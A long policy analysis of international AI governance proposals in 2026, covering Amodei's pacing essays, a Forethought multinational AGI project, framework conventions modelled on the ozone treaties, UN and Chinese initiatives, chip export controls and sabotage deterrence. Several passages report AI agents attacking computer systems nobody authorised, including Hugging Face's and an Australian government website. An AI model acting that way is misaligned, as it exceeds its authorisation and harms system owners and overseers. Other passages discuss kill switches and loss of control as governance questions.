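By September, Amodei's proposals included a role for Beijing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was speeding up its own development and that developers needed time to catch up on safety. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with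 authoritarian ones. The second step needs government help because competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reported that Amodei suggested limited antitrust exemptions.

He wrote that the steps need not come strictly in order. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he would begin with narrow US-China agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, might come later. He also argued that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits.

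In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) kept this plan and praised the White House for agreeing to an incident channel. He still rejected a pause, arguing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Most of the essay is about laws for Congress to pass.

Between June and November, Amodei went from treating China as an outsider that might one day qualify for membership to treating it as a party with which Washington should already be making limited deals. His view of chips did not change. The allies became less prominent, because the June coalition consisted of governments with mutual obligations, while the September version relies mainly on coordination between companies, and nearly all the companies at the frontier are American.

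### A project with nine founders

Amodei left open how the allies would make decisions, a question the research organisation Forethought had tried to answer in January. Its paper *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes one joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the author defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than human experts. The project would then build superintelligence, in the researchers' sense of the word.

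The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already have arrangements for sharing secrets, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. Members would promise not to train any AI model above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval. A training run of that size would take 100,000 H100 chips roughly eight to eleven months at realistic speeds.

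| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Reserve for all countries in good standing | 10% | Not specified |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries only |

The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States alone, or any four founders together, could therefore block a major decision.

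The number of founders matters because their consent could become the only check on the United States. Companies may buy equity but get no votes. If companies bought the entire 23 percent, the United States would own 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent. If the project counted only voting shares, the United States would then pass the two-thirds mark by itself, and only the founders' consent could stop it. The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix does not require their consent.

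The proposal also includes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders.

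Countries that stayed outside but refrained from large training runs would be "in good standing". They would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also collectively get 10 percent of the equity, half divided equally among them and half by population. Any country that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. China could buy in later as a member. The author assumes that Washington would refuse to have China as a founder, and leaves Taiwan off the founders' list to make Chinese participation more likely.

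The author also compares the project with one led by the United Nations. The UN version would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, which would reduce the danger of a race or a war. But governments would be less likely to agree to it, it would require more concessions to authoritarian states, and a deadlock in the Security Council could paralyse it. The author tentatively prefers the smaller group, but worries about bureaucracy, the concentration of power and the novelty of the arrangement. The note is unfinished, and the author does not plan to take it further.

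Forethought and Amodei want a lead for similar reasons but propose different ways to get it. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The author accepts that this would bring AGI sooner because it would also give the project a big enough lead to stop at critical moments. If the Chinese government saw those runs begin, it would have no way of knowing that the project planned to stop.

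### What allies could check

Under Amodei's plan, the outside evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. They could publish their findings with limited restrictions. This would be far easier to arrange at a company in California or London than at one in China, where foreign inspectors would look like spies and Chinese ones could hardly publish against the government's wishes.

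Ryan (2026) objected in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that verification needs "visibility where the risks actually sit", which may be outside the circle of trusted states, and that countries are unlikely to comply with rules they had no part in shaping. For now, though, American companies have the most capable models, and the incident that worried Amodei also happened there. Inspectors with access only to those companies would still see much of the danger. Ryan's point about visibility will matter more as Chinese developers reach the same level, which could take less than a year.

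### Whether the lead is long enough

Amodei wrote in November that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He still thinks this lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and the commentator Zvi agreed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagreed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He believes that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead could cover. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Only if Beijing were determined to race would he have the United States resume, as slowly as it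 could without losing. Amodei also thinks the lead is short, but he wants to lengthen it before bargaining over the hardest limits, whereas Lifland wants to bargain before it runs out.

Amodei's timeline creates a difficulty for his own approach. In June he wrote that another year or two of the present trend would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If he is right, the bargaining power he hopes to build over three to five years would arrive after the systems it was supposed to help control. The narrow agreements could come sooner, but they don't depend on a wider lead. The speed limit is the most urgent measure, and by his account it does require a wider lead.

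Supporters of a wide lead can answer that chips are a better guide to the future than today's test scores. Tarun Chhabra, who met the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024, now heads national security at Anthropic. In his 2025 Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, with output probably around a hundred times larger. Anthropic argued in a 2026 paper that democracies' lead in computing power lets them shape the rules. But Bloomberg's test-score figures show the gap between models shrinking during 2026, so the advantage in chips has not yet produced a growing advantage in public models.

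Washington could also work with other democracies and with China at the same time. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to draft guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification, while countries with national AI institutes collaborate on the same problems.

### How an allied bloc looks from Beijing

An alliance that shares chips among its members, arms itself with AI and hopes to outcompete repressive governments will probably look hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei's January essay also advocated using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. A Chinese official who read that would have reason to treat an allied lead as a threat to the Party's survival and to spend whatever it took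 to close the gap.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the September essay an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from global AI governance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asked how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being labelled a "grave danger", and suggested stressing what both sides could lose.

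Beijing agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel within two weeks of the September essay, so harsh language from a company's chief executive evidently did not stop it. But those commitments required very little of China, and they do not show whether it would accept limits from a stronger opponent.

The advocates of an allied lead also disagree about what China wants. Chhabra told the Senate that the Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" rather than coexistence. If he is right, a lead could deter China or hold it back but would probably not produce a lasting agreement. Amodei's bargaining argument depends on the Chinese government preferring a fair deal to a race it expects to lose.

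### Whether Washington would accept limits from its allies

Forethought's author gives the United States several reasons to share control. Allies would bear part of the cost, their scientists would be more willing to work on the project, and chip suppliers would give it priority. Allies could also apply pressure by withholding lithography machines, closing their markets to American AI, or building a rival program. To strengthen their bargaining position, the author proposes that a few democracies form a coalition before approaching the United States. The author concedes that such threats are far outside present politics, and expects them to become plausible only if governments believe that AGI is close.

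Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes such a bargain unlikely for now. Allies can copy the voluntary American testing scheme, but doing so gives Britain or Japan no say over an American company.

The allies also have reason to doubt that American policy will stay stable. On 12 June, the same month as Amodei's coalition essay, the Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from two of Anthropic's new models, then withdrew the restrictions less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety and governance. A British or Dutch regulator who had planned a shared testing scheme around those models would have had to reconsider it. A coalition in which members "freely share" chips needs a more predictable supplier, though Congress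 could make supply somewhat more predictable by writing allied access into law.

### What would count as evidence

If a lead gives the allies bargaining power, China would likely offer more as the gap widens. After chip rules tighten, it might accept pre-release testing or a limit on AI that improves itself, without asking for the chips in return. If the lead mainly frightens Beijing, China would likely respond to the same tightening by cancelling meetings, weakening safety requirements for Chinese developers, or moving the best work into secret military programs.

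The events of 2026 fit neither prediction well. China agreed to a dialogue while the gap in test scores was narrowing, which suggests it did not need to fall further behind before talking. But American interest in talks rose in the same months, and both governments had a trade truce to protect. The evidence was just as ambiguous in the weeks after Washington moved in mid-November to restrict Chinese use of foreign data centres. There was a pledge in Shenzhen of more cooperation, but no confirmed second session of the dialogue.

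The dialogue's next sessions could be more informative if they take place while the new restrictions are in force. Amodei's case would be stronger if the Chinese delegation discussed testing methods anyway. If the delegation instead demanded chips in return for every safety measure, that would suggest Washington could use its lead as leverage only by giving up some of it.

Internal Chinese documents would be better evidence than either government's public statements, because officials have less reason to posture in them. The closest published equivalent points towards racing. Chhabra told the Senate that in April 2025 Xi urged the Party's leadership to "face up to the gap" in AI and "firmly seize the initiative". Xi was calling for a greater effort to catch up with the United States.

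## The case for including many countries from the start

An agreement among ten democracies would leave most countries without a say, just as a US-China deal would. Advocates of including many countries from the start call that unfair, because people everywhere would suffer if an advanced AI system helped someone release a pathogen or escaped human control. They also doubt that such agreements would work. A government that had no say in a rule has little reason to enforce it, and developers can move to wherever enforcement is weakest.

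Harm from AI has already reached countries far from the leading laboratories. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June 2026 and opened files that were not public, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Australia has no frontier AI company, and nothing the United States and China have published about their incident channel would require either of them to warn Australia.

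By 2024, 118 countries, including 48 of Africa's 54 states, had joined none of seven prominent international AI initiatives. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the UN Security Council in September that developing countries should not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or receive standards they had little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*.

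Some rules need more countries' consent than others to work. A limit on the largest training runs could work for a few years without Belize or Senegal, because neither has the chips for such a run. A rule against helping people build biological weapons would need more countries, because anyone with a downloaded model and some rented machines could break it from almost any country. As training becomes cheaper, limits on training will also need more countries.

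### General duties first, protocols later

A framework convention is meant to bring in many countries without waiting for all of them to agree on details. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) designed one in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Governments would first sign a convention that aims to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks, and make joint decisions about its future. The convention would create little more than a regular conference of its members. Anything more contentious would go into protocols on subjects such as benefit-sharing, military AI or the concentration of power, and countries could sign these one at a time.

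The first protocol would cover public safety. Its members would promise not to allow on their territory any AI system that posed an unacceptable global risk, to enforce common standards, and to let monitors into relevant facilities. The rules would depend on the assessed risk.

| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restriction |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence; national bodies can issue it under global standards |
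| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until better safeguards exist |

Five bodies would run the scheme. If a company wanted to build a model more capable than any before it, a scientific commission would estimate the danger, and a political council would already have set the boundaries between risk tiers. If the risk were manageable, a national regulator could license the model under an international agency's standards, after outside testing and a check that the weights were secure against theft. If the risk were higher but still tolerable, only the joint laboratory could build the model, with the council's permission. An adjudicator would settle disputes between states and recommend penalties to the council.

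Where scientists disagreed about a model's risk, the council would use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. Cass-Beggs and colleagues hope this would push developers to improve how they measure risk. They cite the nuclear industry as an example of the risk societies tolerate. There, the chance of severe core damage must typically stay below one in 10,000 per reactor per year. That standard would be far too lax for global catastrophes. If 20 AI systems each carried that risk for ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 2 percent (200 × 1/10,000).

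A core group could adopt the safety protocol early, and the protocol would eventually apply everywhere. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe what the institutions would do, but they don't say who would belong to the core group, how the council would vote, or what would persuade a leading AI power to hand its most advanced work to a joint laboratory. They acknowledge that states would need incentives to accept such constraints and that much of the technology for monitoring computing power is not ready.

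Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, prefer a hybrid convention that would also have a wide scope but would include specific duties from the start where states already agree. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would be a natural candidate. The hybrid would take longer to negotiate than a text of principles, but countries that joined it would have made specific commitments even if they never signed a protocol.

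### Why the method worked for ozone

The ozone treaties are the best precedent for this approach. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, when scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying atmospheric ozone but could not yet prove it. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their CFC use by the end of the century.

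The Montreal Protocol contained several provisions that an AI agreement could copy. It took effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it, so the first members did not have to act alone. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. Members could tighten the schedule for chemicals it already controlled by a two-thirds vote, without another ratification.

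China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, because they did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the members created a fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member has since ratified the protocol, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls.

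Climate diplomats used the same method with much less success. Nearly every country joined the 1992 climate convention, but the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits only for industrial countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any such deal, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Kyoto took effect in 2005, and Canada later withdrew. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own target, and the United States has left twice. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 percent higher than in 1990.

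CFCs were easier to give up than fossil fuels. A few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. Fossil fuels powered whole economies, and cheap replacements took decades to arrive. The rules for making decisions also differed. Members of the climate convention never agreed on a voting procedure, so they still decide by consensus, and a few objectors can hold up the rest.

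Advanced AI has features of both the ozone and climate cases. Few companies make the strongest models, and few countries make the chips, so a trade restriction like the Montreal Protocol's is at least possible. But AI is spreading through whole economies, as fossil fuels did, and a country that gives up a more capable model has no safe substitute that does the same work. The ozone method therefore looks promising for narrow rules on testing, incident reports or biological weapons, because such rules require countries to give up little. General limits on how capable AI may become would probably meet the same resistance as limits on emissions.

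### What the United Nations has done

The UN has begun the scientific and diplomatic groundwork for a convention, though its members are not negotiating one. The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its co-chairs are the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In a preliminary report published a week before governments met in July, the panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). In September it published an account of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, though it has no power to make companies answer questions.

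Governments discussed the panel's findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 4,000 people took part, including representatives from 170 countries (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The meeting ended with a call for an inclusive and beneficial governance system, wording that almost any government could accept. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the process covers only civilian AI, so it excludes the military uses that Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen.

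During preparations for the Dialogue, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and access to AI. A negotiation that gave every state an equal voice could therefore spend much of its time on access, which is a difficulty for people who want a wide forum mainly for safety.

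The Security Council took up the dangers more directly on 23 September, while the General Assembly was meeting. France called the Council session, its first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Bengio.

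Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue all asked for better reporting of AI incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarised their proposals. Bengio wanted a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting system. Altman wanted fast reporting, secure channels for warnings about new threats, and common standards for measuring what AI systems can do. Amodei repeated his call for a ban on AI help with biological weapons and for common testing rules, and added a notification system and ways for states to check one another's commitments. Delangue suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents did. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bengio also called for governments to license frontier AI.

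The governments were further apart. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed "new global governance structures" and wanted international bodies to share good practice instead, in line with Trump's speech to the General Assembly the day before. Among the other permanent members, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, France wanted countries to write common rules within the UN, Britain stressed safety and openness from companies, Russia said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and China called for solidarity and equal weight on development and security. With the United States and Russia opposed to outside control, a binding resolution on frontier AI had no realistic chance.

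### China's preference and its new organisation

In keeping with its preference for the UN, China supports the scientific panel and the Dialogue. It also leads the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a 38-country organisation based in Shanghai that is outside the UN system. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and nine more joined later. In November China became the first member to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

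The three priorities of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) are to train people and share technology, to match countries that need AI projects with suppliers, and to support the UN's work on AI, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). WAICO's agreement also mentions safe and trustworthy AI, but none of the priorities involves testing frontier models or limiting their development. WAICO's members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no EU or G7 countries.

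Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's earlier proposals. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards policy, left open whether WAICO would bring real pluralism or lead members to adopt Chinese standards. Any state may join, and China has invited the European Commission, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo. If the Commission accepted, it would belong to both the Chinese and American camps, since the EU has already joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains.

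The UN and WAICO suit China for different reasons. At the UN, China can present itself as the defender of countries that American export controls leave behind. It hosts WAICO in Shanghai and supplies much of the technology. Its support for the UN is probably sincere on access and sovereignty, where most members agree with it. It is unknown how far China would accept UN inspectors in its laboratories.

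### What middle powers want

Middle powers, meaning influential countries without one of the two leading AI programs, agree that the United States and China should not decide everything. Speeches reported in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) show that their other aims differ.

President Emmanuel Macron of France said every region should have its own computing power and models, and should be able to audit the systems it uses. He wants more cooperation on AI in space, defence and cybersecurity, but also said France would compete at the frontier. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, which also belongs to WAICO, attacked large technology companies for racing without ethical limits and bypassing the UN. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea worried more about unequal benefits and offered to host a global AI hub. Foreign Secretary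 Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its Group of 20 presidency next year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

Britain's G20 plan may matter most for a framework, because the group includes the United States, China, most of the large middle powers and the EU, yet is small enough to negotiate a text. But the G20 works by consensus, so an American refusal would stop the plan.

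### Slowness, vetoes and weak texts

Supporters of including many countries from the start largely accept the criticism that it would be slow. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in July that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, took about two years to negotiate the first binding international treaty on AI (GPPi, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, 2026), even though most participants already shared a legal tradition. A pause by two countries might gain only about two years. Baerbock said groups of countries should act before everyone agrees.

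The General Assembly can launch treaty talks by a vote, so a convention can avoid the Security Council and its vetoes. But the Assembly cannot make a powerful state sign. A treaty banning nuclear weapons won the votes of 122 countries in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries whose companies are most important to cover.

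Treaties that try to satisfy every country tend to require little. Cass-Beggs and colleagues pointed out that the Council of Europe's treaty lets each government decide how to apply it to private companies, which build nearly all frontier AI. Protocols partly solve this problem by letting willing countries accept stricter duties without waiting for the others. They help only if those countries include the ones where the dangerous work takes place.

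### Letting a few draft and many join

Proposals to start with many countries and proposals to start with a few can be compatible if a small group writes the first protocol and leaves it open to all countries. The United States and the Soviet Union took this approach when they led the drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For the UN process, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommended a single framework instrument with annexes that governments could negotiate and carry out.

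Incident reporting would be a sensible first subject, because the United States and China have already promised each other a channel for it. They could draft the details that the September texts left open, and other governments could comment on the draft at the Dialogue in May 2027 and then sign up to the same duties. Australia would then be entitled to a warning the next time an American company's agent broke into an Australian database, and would have to send warnings of its own.

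A protocol that limited the training of AI models would be harder to open up in this way. Its drafters might copy the Montreal Protocol and have it take effect once states with two-thirds of the world's AI computing power had ratified it. The United States almost certainly has more than a third of that power, so it could block the protocol by staying out. The drafters would also have to decide what latecomers could change. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol after its members had agreed to pay part of the cost. Governments that ranked capacity-building first would probably ask for models, chips or technical training in return for their consent, and the United States and China control most of these.

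## The case against binding limits

A protocol that needed American ratification would fail at present because President Trump opposes international limits on AI. China's government has not offered to slow its developers either. Some American specialists who take the dangers seriously think the rivalry allows little more than warning lines. Opponents of a treaty therefore need other ways to manage a dangerous rival, and the two they discuss most are chip restrictions and the threat of sabotage.

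### Growth and the American lead

At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He argued that the United States leads China and intends to stay ahead. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, as quoted in Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

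Trump also thinks the warnings about AI are false alarms. He compared people who fear that AI will kill everyone with people who once said global warming would do so within 12 years, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. The comparison overlooks warnings from inside the AI industry. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI profits from faster progress, said in September that progress "should be slower", according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026).

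Trump accepts some supervision of AI at home, and told the UN that the Justice Department would watch it closely. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. In the same speech, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), he opposed "anything to control and stifle SI", meaning AI in general.

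The Trump administration will sign international agreements that strengthen the industry. Four days before Trump's speech at the APEC meeting, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

One reply to Trump is that a limit on both countries would not hand the lead to China. His adviser David Sacks answers that nobody could check whether the limit was being kept. According to the Associated Press, he contrasted AI with the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union, when he thinks each side could verify what the other had promised. If inspectors could reliably detect large training runs, Sacks's objection would be much weaker. Trump's would still apply, because even a limit that both sides kept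 would slow the growth he wants.

### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

Chinese officials say more than Trump does about the danger of losing control of AI, but they have not agreed to slow down. On 14 September a Reuters reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about the calls for a slowdown from Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*).

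Bloomberg then asked China's Foreign Ministry to clarify, and to say how it assessed the risk that AI would help someone make biological weapons. In the transcript the ministry published on 15 September, Guo called for governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He said China gave equal weight to development and security, and pointed to a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies risks and recommends safeguards. He did not mention biological weapons or say whether China would slow down.

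In the transcripts, the ministry attacked the way Americans had made the case for a slower pace but did not answer the question of speed, so an American negotiator could still put it to China directly. The press nonetheless treated the ministry's answers as a refusal. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that Beijing had dismissed the American calls, and Sacks said China had "already rejected" a slower pace.

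Beijing is reluctant partly because a slowdown would lock in the present ranking of countries in AI. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay proposed pacing AI development and also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and to crack down on its use of data centres abroad. In KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society summarised the Chinese objection: if the United States wants help with safety while it restricts China's computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

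Chinese officials also make an argument about fairness. Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin told a workshop for 37 countries in September that conflict would grow if a few countries and companies monopolised AI, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value*. That month Xi offered to set up an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. A cap on the most capable models would restrict what China could give away, which is one of the ways it wins partners.

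Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media set a condition for serious talks, the Associated Press reported. It said the United States must first show that safety rules are "equally effective for its own model companies". The account does not speak for the government, but Trump's refusal to regulate gives Beijing an easy answer to any American request for Chinese limits.

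### McGuire's assessment

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, worked on China and AI at the National Security Council under President Biden. He thinks the dialogue and promised incident channel that came out of the September summit may be close to the most that the present US-China relationship allows. According to VOA, he reasons that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The United States therefore does not want to bargain away its lead, and China has no reason to accept second place. McGuire still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks and lower suspicion.

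Before the May summit, McGuire wrote that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" and that only a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure on export controls" could change its calculations. On this view, which Amodei shares, a wider chip gap could eventually make China willing to accept real limits.

The record so far fits McGuire's assessment. His colleague Rush Doshi called the September dialogue "thinner than expected" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* (2026), and the Shenzhen meeting added only a spoken understanding on military decisions. But that record covers only a few months. The assessment could also be self-fulfilling, because if Washington tightens controls expecting nothing from talks, Beijing has less reason to offer anything.

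Even a warning line would require some regulation at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that made major AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on when to alert each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He suggested an AI agent breaking into websites in either country as one possible trigger. An administration that left reporting entirely to its companies might learn of an intrusion too late to warn anyone.

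### Chip controls in place of a treaty

Export controls appeal to opponents of a treaty because Washington can impose, tighten or relax them without China's consent. Chip restrictions limit the computing power Chinese developers can put into a model without constraining American developers.

US export controls long allowed Chinese companies to rent American chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap.

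1. The supplier must find out who will use the computing power, including who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses to say, the supplier must resolve the matter before going ahead.
2. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will give a company based in China, or one with a Chinese parent, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Data centres that share work count as one.
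3. If the data centre takes on such a customer later, it needs authorisation for the chips it already has.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) described these duties. The restriction also applies to companies from other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. Separately, the rule requires licences for all shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those to recipients headquartered in the United States that report monthly.

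The rule's threshold of twelve million units is the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At full speed, these chips would perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and take a little over four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. At realistic speeds, that run would take roughly eight to thirteen years, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take ten to fifteen months. The rule makes it impractical to train a frontier model on rented chips without a licence, but leaves room for smaller projects. A company could still rent just under the threshold at several unconnected sites, which would help it run finished models but not train a large one.

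The rule's effect on diplomacy is harder to judge. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue with China, therefore also runs a department behind the restriction China resents most. The Straits Times reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China could retaliate strongly, because American industry depends on Chinese rare earths and other minerals.

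Chip controls also do not address some dangers. CSIS distinguished them from the problem of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs and so gains some of its abilities with less computing power. And while controls could delay a dangerous Chinese system, they would not delay one built by an American laboratory.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a different restraint called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Rivals would meet any state's aggressive pursuit of AI dominance with "the threat of preventive sabotage", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*.

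1. A state that built superintelligence first, in the researchers' sense of the word, could dominate every other state. If it lost control of the system, it would endanger them anyway.
2. Its rivals would therefore see a project close to success as a threat to their survival.
3. They could probably stop it. A large training run needs big data centres, a great deal of electricity and staff whom spies can recruit. Saboteurs could start with a covert cyberattack that spoils the run, and a government could go as far as a missile strike on the data centre.
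4. Each state knows this, so it expects a dash for dominance to end in a ruined project or a war.
5. No state makes the dash, even though none has signed a treaty or trusts the others.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the leading AI powers are already in a state of "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each is deterred from seeking dominance in AI because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. But nuclear retaliation would follow an obvious attack, while a state would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before it was finished, when the evidence was still incomplete.

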